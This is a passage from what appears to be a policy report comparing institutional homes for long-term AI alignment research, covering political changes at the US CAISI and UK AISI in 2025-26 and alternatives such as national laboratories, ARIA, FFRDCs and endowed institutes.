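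The halt had exceptions, such as the joint assessment of Kimi K3 with UK AISI, which appeared on NIST's website in July. But Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with the Chinese Communist Party, complained to Lutnick in August that CAISI had stopped publishing on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. The administration had told CAISI to study both in its AI plan of July 2025, so if Khanna is right, the halt deprived the administration of some of the research it had asked for.

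### Orders from the White House

By October the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The federal government had replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", which some experts consider more aspirational than accurate (Terrill, 2026, *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*).

A more important change came the same month. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report by The Information that three senior officials from the centre would move to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, around the time of Burns's removal, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official said poor coordination with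 the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House made decisions about AI.

In November the Associated Press described a looser arrangement in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). Two former officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff, said that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. The article says that the centre had no permanent leader, had lost staff and had stopped publishing its research. Critics feared that someone might alter or tone down the centre's findings to please the industry.

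The White House did not answer the agency's specific questions about the centre. It said in a statement that Trump had set up a Super Intelligence Force and had asked his council of science advisers for a report on the risks, and that he would ensure continued American leadership.

Two news organisations with different sources report that the White House has taken more control, and nobody quoted in either report denies it. Neither gives an example of an altered finding. Some people told the Associated Press that working closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, both of which would help it. Transformer describes the centre as sidelined, with only a small part in decisions such as the temporary block on Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

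Two people who knew the centre said its technical work continued through at least the first half of the year. Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of debate as an alignment method, was still its head of AI safety. CAISI therefore had someone who could lead long-term alignment research, but its remit did not cover much of that research.

### What a law would protect

The *AI Security and Innovation Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), a bill in the House of Representatives, would establish the centre in law and rename it again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the bill on 18 June with four other members, including the Democrat Valerie Foushee. The House science committee approved it a week later, unanimously according to Roll Call.

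The bill seems to have stalled after the committee vote. AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), an entry in a tracker of science legislation, lists five Republican and two Democratic co-sponsors and no later action. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and bills that have not passed both chambers by then lapse. Obernolte would then have to reintroduce it, though the unanimous vote gives him a good basis for doing so.

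The law would mainly protect the centre's existence. A president could no longer abolish it just by reorganising the Commerce Department, and its duties would not depend on each new secretary. Transformer argues that this stability might also help it recruit. But legal protection has limits. The Trump administration dismantled the US Agency for International Development in 2025, even though Congress had given it a basis in law in 1998.

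A founding law gives even less protection to the people in charge. When Weeks moved to dismiss Astin, the Bureau of Standards had existed in law since 1901. *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (DLA Piper, 2026) describes a related draft that would have the Commerce Secretary appoint CAISI's director. A secretary with that power could presumably also dismiss a director after four days, unless Congress set a fixed term or required a stated reason for dismissal.

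The bill could also lead to less publication. According to PolicyRisk's summary, *AI Security and Innovation Act*, companies could ask for confidential evaluations, and the law would shield what they share from public disclosure and from use by regulators. Companies would probably tell the centre more on those terms, but a scientist there would need a separate right to publish methods and general results, much like the one METR negotiated with Anthropic.

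The bill has another drawback for alignment research. It would give CAISI the job of measuring risks, running voluntary evaluations and promoting voluntary standards, which is roughly what it does now. That would give testers more security, but adding basic research to the centre's work would then require a change in the law, whereas today a willing secretary could order it.

### The British institute under three prime ministers

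UK AISI has no founding law either, and it changed its name even more often, going through four names in 22 months. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government announced the Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023, renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September, and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November. Keir Starmer's Labour government, elected in July 2024, renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

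The change of governing party in 2024 was the institute's first political test. Within a month Labour had shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects that the Conservatives had promised, including a supercomputer in Edinburgh, but it kept the institute. The new government was looking for savings and could easily have closed a young team closely associated with Sunak, so the institute's survival is decent evidence of support in both parties.

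In 2026, under Andy Burnham, the institute moved from DSIT to the centre of government, though its website still listed it under DSIT at the end of November. Narayan, the AI minister, has posts in the Cabinet Office and in a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, whose name suggests that it took over much of DSIT's work. Staff may lose time to new budget codes and approval forms during such a move, but a theorist can largely ignore these changes.

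The leaders changed too. Transformer reports that a former chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, became interim director in September 2025. A year later the director was Henry de Zoete, formerly Sunak's adviser on AI. By 30 November 2026 he shared the post with Nate Burnikell, according to the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). Irving was no longer chief scientist by then. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI, gave up both jobs at the end of September for personal reasons, as the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced.

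The British institute seems more stable than the American one, though not by much if one counts only departures. It lost its two most senior technical leaders within months of each other, but Leung became vice-chair, Irving still advises the institute, and Hogarth has chaired it or led its predecessor since 2023. All three can explain to a new director why a project exists. A Labour government has also put a Conservative prime minister's adviser in charge of UK AISI, and it is hard to imagine the present White House choosing a Biden adviser to run CAISI.

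### Whether the research changed with the name

When ministers replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name, many people expected it to drop its broader concerns. The government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and announced a new team to study criminal use of AI. Hogarth said the institute had concentrated on security from the start.

The published work mostly supports him. As the AI Safety Institute, it tested models for help with cyber attacks and with chemical and biological weapons, measured how easily users could get around safeguards, released Inspect and began to write about safety cases, and it continued this work after the renaming. Its early results, in February 2024, also covered racial bias in an image generator, the kind of work the new remit discouraged. The 2025 agenda still included manipulation and disruption to society, so it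 did not narrow to crime and national defence.

Alignment research grew in the six months after the UK institute dropped the word "Safety" from its name. The alignment agenda, the paper on prover-estimator debate and the Alignment Project all appeared in that period. Irving had joined in 2024 and some of this work was probably already under way, so the new name did not cause the growth, but it clearly did not prevent it. In the US, the renaming came with a new mission and a shift in focus towards Chinese models. Researchers considering a job at either institute would learn more from its recent papers than from its name.

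### Which changes damage long research

A new remit hurts researchers whose subject falls outside it. When the British institute's remit changed in 2025, scientists who had joined to study bias had good reason to leave, while those working on debate as an alignment method had better prospects than before. Ministers could as easily decide next year that debate is too academic. The alignment team's best protection is probably its connection to safety cases, because the team can show a minister which claim about a real system each theorem is meant to support.

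Changes of leadership do more damage when they are frequent. If a new director needs three months to learn what each team is doing and decide what to keep, that takes up 5 per cent of a five-year term, but it would have taken up all of Fall's. A vacancy may protect an existing project for a while, since nobody is in a position to cancel it, but an acting head who also runs NIST is unlikely to start a ten-year project.

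A ban on publishing is particularly harmful to theory. Outside researchers could correct the theorem about prover-estimator debate only because they could read the paper. If the government had kept the paper secret, the institute might still be building safety cases on a false theorem. Testers lose less, because they can report an unpublished flaw to the company concerned, which can then fix it.

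Secret bodies can do excellent fundamental research, but they may not be allowed to publish it. Mathematicians at GCHQ discovered the main ideas of public-key cryptography, which now protects most internet traffic, in the early 1970s. They had no permission to publish, and the technique became public only when American academics discovered it independently a few years later. A method for training honest AI systems could be kept secret in the same way. AI companies would then have to rediscover it, and by that time they might already have built systems that needed it.

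The effect of a shorter chain of command is harder to judge. Both institutes moved closer to their head of government in 2026. In Britain the Treasury announced the extra £120 million soon afterwards, and the two events may be connected. But a prime minister's office deals with urgent problems, and its officials will ask the institute's scientists for help. UK AISI's alignment team could cope with being close to the prime minister if its managers handled the urgent questions and passed on only the few that needed a theorist.

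### Accountability and interference

There is a good case for letting elected governments redirect public science. Taxpayers pay for it, and a scientist who thinks debate theory deserves £10 million a year has no more right to the money than a minister who would spend it on vaccines. Trump had promised before the election to repeal Biden's order on AI. Biden had set up the US institute without a vote in Congress, and it would be odd if his successor needed one to change it. Researchers who can't be redirected may also drift into work that matters only to them.

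This supports letting ministers decide what an institute studies and how much it spends, but not what it finds. Whether a model can help people make weapons, for example, does not depend on which party is in power, and voters need honest findings to judge how well ministers are doing.

An institute is accountable if it has to explain its work and spending to elected representatives. Interference means using political power to change or hide a particular finding, or to punish the people who reached it. Weeks's attempt to dismiss Astin was interference because it followed a test result he disliked. The two renamings of 2025 were not interference, because ministers announced them openly, gave reasons and set priorities for future work without changing or hiding any finding.

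Other American decisions are harder to classify. There may be a good reason for the pause in publishing, since it covered model reports in general and details of a model's hacking ability could help attackers. But the administration has not properly explained the pause in public or said when it will end. A president may choose his officials, and Burns, as a former Anthropic employee, had a possible conflict of interest in overseeing tests of Anthropic's models. But his employment history was known when he got the job, so the quarrel with Anthropic is a more likely explanation for his removal.

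Informal orders are the most worrying for research because they leave little evidence. If Kratsios asked in writing for a test to stop, a congressional committee could demand the document and question him about it. A suggestion in a conversation may leave no record, and staff who wanted to keep their jobs might follow it without being told to.

The House of Commons Business and Trade Committee asked UK AISI for a meeting in July 2026, as part of an inquiry into AI and the future of work. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (Byrne, 2026), a letter to de Zoete dated 7 September, the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, complained that the institute had left the request unconfirmed for almost two months. The institute had then offered a date in the party conference recess, when members would be away. Byrne asked for a reply by 15 September and sent a copy to Narayan.

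The institute had a security incident to investigate over the summer and a series of new models to test. That explains some delay, but a body of its size has enough staff to answer a letter. Byrne was asking for evidence, not trying to influence any result, and the meeting would have taken a few people a few hours. An institute that wants ministers to leave its researchers alone for ten years needs support in Parliament, and ignoring a committee makes that support harder to win.

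American lawmakers have waited longer. In October Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Lutnick that his department had not formally replied to any of her oversight requests in nearly two years. *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (House Science Committee Democrats, 2026) concerns the whole Commerce Department. Lofgren is also in the minority, whose requests administrations of both parties tend to neglect, whereas Byrne chairs his committee. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the White House also withheld key documents from the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, despite a September agreement that followed a lawsuit.

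CAISI has therefore come under closer political control while becoming less accountable to Congress. A better arrangement would reduce political control and increase accountability to the legislature. Ministers would publicly set an institute's broad priorities every few years, and its director would appear before a legislative committee on fixed dates. The chief scientist would decide what to publish, and anyone who withheld a finding for security reasons would have to tell a committee. UK AISI could adopt most of this now without a new law, but a later prime minister could also abandon it without one.

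## National laboratories and other public forms

UK AISI is part of a government department, as CAISI is in the US, and has no separate legal existence, so a later prime minister could withdraw any promise of scientific independence made to it. Other public research bodies have their own boards, employ their own staff or work under long contracts, and several have lasted for decades. Some of the obstacles to long-term alignment research may therefore come from the form that governments chose in 2023 rather than from public funding itself.

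### How a US national laboratory works

During the Second World War, the US government asked the University of California to run the laboratory at Los Alamos, which designed the first atomic bombs. The government owned the site, buildings and equipment, while the university supplied the managers and employees. Sixteen of the Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories now work this way, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia's Government Owned/Contractor Operated heritage*.

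A physicist at such a laboratory can spend her whole career on government research without becoming a civil servant. The contractor that runs the laboratory employs her, so it can hire her without a federal hiring competition and pay her more than the federal salary cap. The government reimburses the contractor and checks that salaries are reasonable, so she would still earn much less than at an AI company.

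The 16 laboratories are among the federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), which the government pays for and a company, university or non-profit runs under a long-term agreement. Regulations limit each agreement to five years, but the sponsoring agency can renew it repeatedly. The contract to operate a laboratory can run longer. Schneidmiller reported in *No Protests Filed Against Sandia Lab Contract Award* that a Honeywell subsidiary won the Sandia contract in December 2016, worth $2.6 billion a year over a decade if the government used all its options to extend it. Such a contract doesn't set how much the laboratory can spend, because Congress votes on the money every year.

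The laboratories can also spend a small part of their budgets on research that their own scientists propose. Congress set this share at 5 to 7 per cent for the three nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia. If the share applied to all of Sandia's $2.6 billion, it would provide between $130 million and $182 million a year, more than UK AISI's planned budget of about $80 million. Scientists compete for the money within their laboratory, and a project usually lasts no more than three years. A debate theorist would have to win three or four competitions to fund a decade's work, though the judges would at least know her and her earlier results.

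The sponsor determines how much freedom scientists have with the rest of the budget. The Federation of American Scientists cites a panel of experts who thought the best sponsors set the objectives and let the laboratory choose the projects. NASA works roughly this way with the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which the California Institute of Technology manages and which can propose its own missions. The Department of Energy began overseeing its laboratories more closely after concerns about how it managed them, and people then worried about micromanagement.

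### What the laboratories do on AI safety

Most of the laboratories' agreements with AI companies are about using AI or preventing its misuse. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for scientists at the three weapons laboratories. That August, Anthropic announced a program it had built with the laboratories and the agency that oversees nuclear weapons to separate worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. The program was 96 per cent accurate in early tests. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a plan to speed up science with AI. The Department of Energy soon signed agreements under it with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

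Anthropic could not have built a good nuclear filter alone, because the people who know which questions are dangerous have security clearances. That is a strong reason to do such work in a national laboratory, but the filter is a safeguard against misuse, not alignment research. Oak Ridge National Laboratory has a centre that studies attacks on AI systems, which is also security research. Some laboratory scientists do basic work on why neural networks make mistakes and how to measure the networks' uncertainty. This is closer to alignment, but no national laboratory appears to have a team like UK AISI's debate team.

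The laboratories would have to recruit such a team from outside. Kraprayoon (2025) argues in *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, a memo for the Federation of American Scientists, that much of the critical expertise is now in universities, start-ups and AI companies rather than in traditional government laboratories.

National laboratories have one advantage that UK AISI lacks. Companies worry that their model weights will be stolen, and a laboratory that already guards bomb designs is one of the few places outside a company that might keep a copy safe. The Venado agreement suggests that OpenAI is willing to consider such an arrangement. However, OpenAI supplied the model for scientists to use in their own fields. Alignment researchers would need permission to retrain it, examine its internals and publish their findings.

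### Sandia under the Bell System

Bell managers ran Sandia, a national laboratory, for 44 years. Sandia began in 1945 as Z Division, the part of Los Alamos that designed, tested and assembled the non-nuclear parts of bombs. In 1949 David Lilienthal, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, recommended that AT&T take it over. On 13 May President Truman wrote to AT&T's president, Leroy Wilson, that the work "should have the best possible technical direction" (letter reprinted in Sandia Lab News, 1974).

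Wilson had doubts. When Lilienthal and two colleagues visited him on 30 May, he raised the government's pending antitrust suit against the Bell System and the amount of defence work it would have to do, according to Sandia Lab News (2019). He also wanted to do the job without profit or fee. The government agreed, and Furman, in *Establishing the Legal Framework for the Interaction of Science, Government, and Industry*, describes the arrangement as unique. Western Electric took control on 1 November through a new subsidiary. Because AT&T could not profit from steering Sandia's work, the staff were more sheltered from commercial demands than their colleagues at Bell Labs.

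According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia and Its Management Contractor*, the government chose AT&T because it was strong in both research and manufacturing. The company sent Sandia people who knew how to connect the two. Morgan Sparks, who had helped develop the transistor at Bell Labs, ran Sandia for much of the 1970s. Sandia did not have what Sandia Lab News (1995) calls a "home-grown" president until 1989, when Al Narath took over, and even he had just spent five years as a vice-president at Bell Labs.

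Bell's way of finding research problems worked at Sandia too. In the early 1960s, the physicist Willis Whitfield got a practical problem from the people who made tiny mechanical parts for weapons. Dust was spoiling the parts. He designed a room in which filtered air flows steadily from one side to the other and carries the dust away. Chip makers and hospitals soon adopted the design.

The weapons work also made Sandia a different kind of laboratory. Sandia National Laboratories' *History* describes the early organisation as a single-mission engineering body. It mostly did what Kelly called specific development, for a customer with a delivery date. American law treats much information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment it exists, so scientists needed clearances, which excluded nearly all foreigners, and outsiders could not check the core work.

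Sandia's research on other subjects grew. By 1993, when its budget was about $1.8 billion a year, it was spending $250 million a year on energy and the environment and was also studying nuclear fusion, according to Physics Today (1993). But Sandia never had Bell Labs' reputation for fundamental science, although the same company ran both labs for 35 years before the Bell System broke up. Good managers and steady money were evidently not enough to earn that reputation. It is unclear from this comparison whether public ownership mattered, because the labs also differed in mission and secrecy.

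Sandia outlasted the Bell System. It stayed under AT&T after the 1984 break-up, but in May 1992 AT&T announced that it would not renew the contract (Sandia Lab News, 1993). Martin Marietta, a defence company, took over in October 1993, and Narath stayed in charge. A Honeywell subsidiary became the third operator in 2017. A researcher who joined in 1990 could have kept the same office under all three companies. However, much of this stability comes from Sandia's work on nuclear weapons, which every American government since 1945 has wanted to maintain. Alignment research has no comparable guarantee of political support.

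### Britain's Laboratory of Molecular Biology

The Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge supported long-term research without secrecy or weapons work. In 1937, Max Perutz began using X-rays to study haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in blood, and he needed 22 years to work out its structure. From 1947, the Medical Research Council, a public funder, paid for a small unit in Cambridge where he worked with John Kendrew, a chemist studying a similar protein. Francis Crick and James Watson were working in the unit when they discovered the structure of DNA in 1953. The unit moved into its own building in 1962, and all four men won Nobel Prizes that year.

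The Medical Research Council funds the laboratory in blocks of about five years. Group leaders have depended much less on outside grants than professors do, and they work for a research council, so civil-service hiring rules do not apply. In 1999 Venki Ramakrishnan left a professorship in Utah for a lower salary in Cambridge because he wanted steady support for a risky attempt to map the ribosome, which builds proteins in cells. He shared a Nobel Prize for the work ten years later. His move suggests that some excellent scientists will accept lower pay for longer support, which a two-year appointment at UK AISI cannot provide.

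Alignment differs from this kind of biology in ways that matter for a long programme. Haemoglobin did not change between 1937 and 1959, but an AI model that a researcher starts to study in 2027 will be obsolete long before 2049. Companies can also withdraw the models that researchers study, whereas Perutz could get haemoglobin from blood. He could test a proposed structure against his X-ray pictures, while the hardest alignment problems arise because people cannot check the answer. A five-year delay in alignment research could also put people in danger, which was not true of research on haemoglobin.

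These differences matter less for theory. A theorem about debate will still be true decades from now, and theorists, like Perutz, need patient funders more than new equipment. The Cambridge laboratory is therefore a reasonable model for the mathematical half of an alignment programme, but it offers less guidance for the half that experiments on real systems.

### ARIA's legal protections

The research agency ARIA is an arm's-length body, with its own board and legal identity, outside a minister's daily direction. UK Parliament's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022* (2022) prevents ministers from dissolving it within ten years of the Act's passage. The Act received Royal Assent on 24 February 2022, according to the UK government's *Explanatory Notes* (2022), so this protection lasts until February 2032. After that, a minister who wanted to dissolve ARIA would have to consult the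 agency and win a vote in both Houses of Parliament.

ARIA employs its own staff and is not part of the Crown. Its chair appoints the executives, except for the first chief executive, whom the minister chose. The minister can block the chair's choices only on grounds of national security. The Act lets the agency give particular weight to the possible benefits of research that is likely to fail, which gives managers a defence when an expensive project produces nothing.

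ARIA has other freedoms under its agreement with DSIT, its sponsoring department (*ARIA Framework Agreement*, 2023). ARIA, not ministers, chooses the programmes. It decides what to announce and when, and it needed only one approved business case for its whole first multi-year budget. For ten years from September 2022, it can pay 24 senior people more than the Treasury's usual thresholds. Twenty of those posts, about twice the number of people on UK AISI's alignment team at the time, are for scientists, programme managers and heads of units. ARIA is also exempt from public procurement rules, according to its *Managed IT Service*, a document for potential suppliers.

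The Act protects the agency's existence much better than its funding. The minister may give ARIA grants but does not have to, and ARIA loses any part of its annual grant that it has not drawn by the end of the financial year. A hostile government could leave the agency open and give it almost nothing. It could also ask Parliament to repeal the Act, or use the minister's power to give binding directions on national security. Such directions would be easier to justify for AI than for most sciences. A ten-year alignment programme starting in January 2027 would lose the protection against dissolution about halfway through.

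ARIA's freedom from interference also makes it less accountable. It does not have to answer Freedom of Information requests, although it reports to Parliament and publishes most of its grants. The row over its chair's job at Anthropic shows why outsiders might want it to disclose more.

ARIA could legally house an alignment laboratory, because the Act allows it to do research itself as well as fund others. So far it has worked mainly as a funder, so the example below is a test of its protections but not of how well it would house researchers.

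### The Safeguarded AI programme

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes a £59 million programme that aims to make AI systems supply mathematical proofs with their work. To produce a program that controls an electricity grid, for example, people would first write a mathematical model of the grid and a list of limits it must stay within. An AI system would then write the program and a certificate, which is an argument that the program keeps the modelled grid within those limits. A small, trusted checker could verify the certificate, so nobody would have to read half a million lines.

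People would still have to check the model and the limits, since a valid proof about an inaccurate model of the grid guarantees nothing about the real grid. The method suits tasks with exact requirements. It would be hard to use for the kind of question debate is meant for, such as whether an AI adviser has honestly summarized the evidence on a new drug, but it addresses the same difficulty as the debate research.

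The programme has changed a lot since 2024. According to Ammann's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), the original plan aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should reach the world only through "gatekeepers" that check such proofs. She thinks timely international agreement on this has become less likely. The programme now focuses on making society more resilient, starting with secure software.

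The programme's first big change took only a few conversations. In autumn 2025 David Dalrymple, then its director, was about to choose a team to develop specialised machine learning. He told colleagues that he would probably choose nobody, because ordinary frontier models would soon have most of the abilities he needed. ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" and the chief executive agreed during a call, according to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). The agency moved the £18 million for that work to mathematical tools, and later cancelled a second planned call for proposals, on physical systems such as energy grids.

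Dalrymple has since become an adviser, and Ammann has taken over as director. The programme will end in late 2027, about three and a half years after it began. ARIA's *Funded projects* shows that by autumn 2026 the agency was inviting proposals on cybersecurity and had closed several of the theory projects. One was Vanessa Kosoy's project on a learning-theoretic approach to AI safety, probably the closest of them to UK AISI's alignment agenda. Some of the closed projects may have finished on schedule.

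ARIA's freedom saved time and money, since a civil servant who wanted to cancel a competition just before the deadline would probably have needed weeks of meetings. ARIA also used the savings well by its own standards. Companies were going to improve the machine learning anyway, but they might neglect the mathematical tools, which Ammann calls long-horizon bets.

The same freedom, though, gives researchers less security than the agency itself has. The law protects ARIA for ten years, but a director can end a line of research at short notice, and the whole programme lasts less than four years. A theorist who needs a decade would need to find a new supportive director at least twice. ARIA could offer her a longer commitment under current law, but that would conflict with its practice of moving money quickly when circumstances change.

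### Institutes at universities and research councils

Some governments have placed their AI safety institutes with existing research bodies rather than in the civil service. Singapore designated a research centre at Nanyang Technological University as its institute in 2024. Canada founded its institute later that year with C$50 million over five years. Part of the money goes to researchers through the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, a non-profit that funds scientists at many universities. The National Research Council, a public research body, works on the government's priorities.

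These arrangements are cheap to start and make hiring easier. A professor at a Canadian university already has a permanent job and can publish what she likes, and her department can recruit doctoral students from anywhere. But she has less access to frontier models and is unlikely to meet AI company engineers or government testers in her daily work.

A university can also lose interest in an institute. Oxford closed its Future of Humanity Institute, a pioneer in research on AI risk, in April 2024, although the institute had raised several million pounds a year at its peak. *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* (Wallsten, 2026) argues that an interdisciplinary centre with outside money and a higher profile than its department did not fit a university set up to manage faculty and degrees. It does not blame the institute's research or a lack of donors.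 Moving an institute from a ministry to a university may therefore replace the risk of losing political support with the risk of losing the university's support.

Wallsten also cites a 2004 study of six interdisciplinary university centres. The centres had enough money and willing researchers, but most worked as "loosely connected individuals searching for intersections" rather than as teams with a shared problem. UK AISI's safety cases might help a university group avoid this, because they give theorists and experimenters a common list of gaps to fill. However, the professors' promotions would still depend on their own departments.

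### A national AI laboratory at the Commerce Department

The Federation of American Scientists wants the Commerce Department to sponsor a new federally funded research and development center (FFRDC), the National AI Laboratory. It would study how to measure and evaluate AI models, develop standards, look for security risks and advise on export controls. Its work would range from fundamental research to quick responses and include interpretability (understanding how a model works inside), robustness and control.

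The federation suggests that a prototype with dozens of staff might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. For the full laboratory, it points to the Software Engineering Institute, an FFRDC at Carnegie Mellon University with about 700 staff and an annual budget of $130 million. That is about $186,000 per person for everything, including computers and offices, which is less than the federal salary cap of $195,200.

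The main argument for the laboratory is that it could pay above the cap, but on this budget it could do so only for some staff. If it paid 100 researchers $390,000 each, twice the cap, that would take $39 million and leave about $152,000 for each of the other 600 staff, which would again have to cover all the computing. A smaller laboratory with the same money could pay much better. The legal form removes the cap, but Congress would still have to provide the extra money.

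Setting it up would also take about 18 months, judging by recent FFRDCs. The department would have to publish at least three notices over 90 days, show that no existing body could do the work, and find an organisation to run the laboratory. Commerce announced its current FFRDC, which covers cybersecurity, in April 2013 and awarded the contract to MITRE, a non-profit, in September 2014. On that timetable, a laboratory announced in January 2027 would open around July 2028, roughly when Irving's range for the arrival of superintelligence begins.

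The choice of sponsor is a more serious weakness. Under the federation's plan, contracts from Commerce and NIST would determine the laboratory's priorities. Commerce narrowed CAISI's mission in 2025 and left it without a permanent director in 2026. A scientist at the new laboratory would be harder to dismiss than one at CAISI, but a commerce secretary who disliked alignment research could stop ordering it. Regulations also require a sponsor to have enough expertise to judge an FFRDC's work. The federation expects CAISI to provide that expertise, but CAISI has since lost staff.

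An FFRDC might be a better choice for assessing models. Regulations require it to serve the public interest, be free of conflicts of interest and disclose its affairs to its sponsor. They also let it see sensitive government and supplier data that ordinary contractors could not, so it has experience of keeping commercial secrets. AI companies might trust it more than a regulator. But urgent tests could crowd out slow research there, as they could at UK AISI, unless Commerce gave the researchers a separate budget.

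Kraprayoon proposes a consortium instead of a laboratory. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds risky military research, would lead it with the National Science Foundation. AI companies would provide access to their models and computing credits. In return, they would get early access to results, a share of the intellectual property, and publicly funded research on problems the companies encounter in deployment.

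A consortium would bring researchers closer to frontier models than a new laboratory could promise to, and it could start under existing law. It would also give companies a large say in choosing problems. A company that needs help with this year's AI agents has little reason to ask for a theory of debate between systems that do not exist yet. Since the researchers would stay with their own employers, the consortium would also do little to put theorists and engineers in the same building.

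### An endowed institute outside government

Wallsten doubts that any government body can stay independent for long enough. He proposes an institute away from Washington and Brussels, with about 14 resident scholars and a budget of roughly $12 million a year. An endowment would fund it, and the donors could never take the money back. His model is the Santa Fe Institute, a private centre for basic science in New Mexico that has survived for four decades with a small resident faculty and many affiliates who keep their jobs elsewhere.

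His evidence about governments is mixed. He treats the renaming of UK AISI as a failure like the overhaul of its American counterpart, though the British institute's alignment work grew in the following months. His worry about drift is more convincing. He argues that institutions tend to do what they can measure, and that AI safety institutes test models because testing is measurable.

An endowment would give researchers the steadiest funding, but it requires a lot of capital. An institute that spends 4 per cent of its capital each year would need $300 million to produce $12 million. The £120 million that the British government announced for UK AISI in October would yield £4.8 million a year on the same terms, enough for 24 people at £200,000 each for as long as the investments hold up. Spending the £120 million directly would employ 50 people for 12 years, which is clearly better value if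 very capable AI arrives soon.

Wallsten's institute would study how to govern AI, and he says it should not need access to companies' models because its questions are about actors and incentives. An alignment institute could copy the endowment but not the lack of access, because some alignment researchers have to find out whether real training produces honest models. For them, a small institute in the desert with no models or engineers would be close to what Pierce meant by "sterile". It could still suit pure theorists who regularly visited people with access.

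Secure funding also makes it harder to close an institute that has stopped being useful. Wallsten suggests that outsiders review the work, and that the founders revise or abandon the design if the research has not informed a single decision after five years. This rule is sensible for policy research but would be much too strict for alignment theory, since companies had not adopted debate eight years after Irving and his colleagues proposed it.

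Other reformers want a public body big enough to build its own models, like CERN, the European physics laboratory. Wallsten mentions a design from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, for a laboratory with 3,000 staff and a budget of €35 billion. Its scientists could retrain a frontier model without asking a company or the White House, which no other form here allows. He expects political fights over the laboratory's location, funding and control. It would also add another developer to the race, and its managers might face the same pressure as companies to release new models.

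### How the forms compare

The table compares these forms on the four conditions from Bell Labs, plus hiring and political durability. The entries are judgements about what each form usually allows, and a good director or a generous minister could secure better conditions in most cases.

| Form | Steady money | Theorists and engineers together | Shelter from commercial demands | Contact with frontier AI | Hiring | Political durability |
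|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Four-year plan, not binding | Yes, but few theorists | Good for theorists, weaker for testers | Good, but voluntary | Fast, often for two years | Fair; no founding law |
| CAISI | One year at a time | Mostly testers | Fair | Good, but voluntary | Federal pay cap | Poor |
| US national laboratory | Long contracts, yearly budgets | Strong | Strong | Mostly as a user of models | Outside the civil service; often needs clearances | Strong for the laboratory, weaker for each project |
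| New FFRDC at Commerce | Five-year agreement, yearly budgets | Possible | Strong | Not guaranteed | Above the pay cap if Congress pays | Depends on the Commerce Department |
| ARIA | Secure agency, short programmes | Weak; teams work in different places | Strong | Weak | Own staff; 24 exempt senior posts | Strong until February 2032 |
| Research-council laboratory, as in Cambridge | Strong | Strong | Strong | Weak | Outside the civil service, modest pay | Strong |
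| University institute | Varies with grants | Possible, but departments pull people apart | Good | Weak | Flexible, open to foreigners | Depends on the university |
| Endowed institute | Strongest | Limited by size | Strongest | Weak | Free of government rules | Strong |
| Public laboratory on the CERN pattern | Needs several governments to agree | Strong | Fair | Strongest, with its own models | Probably flexible | Untested |
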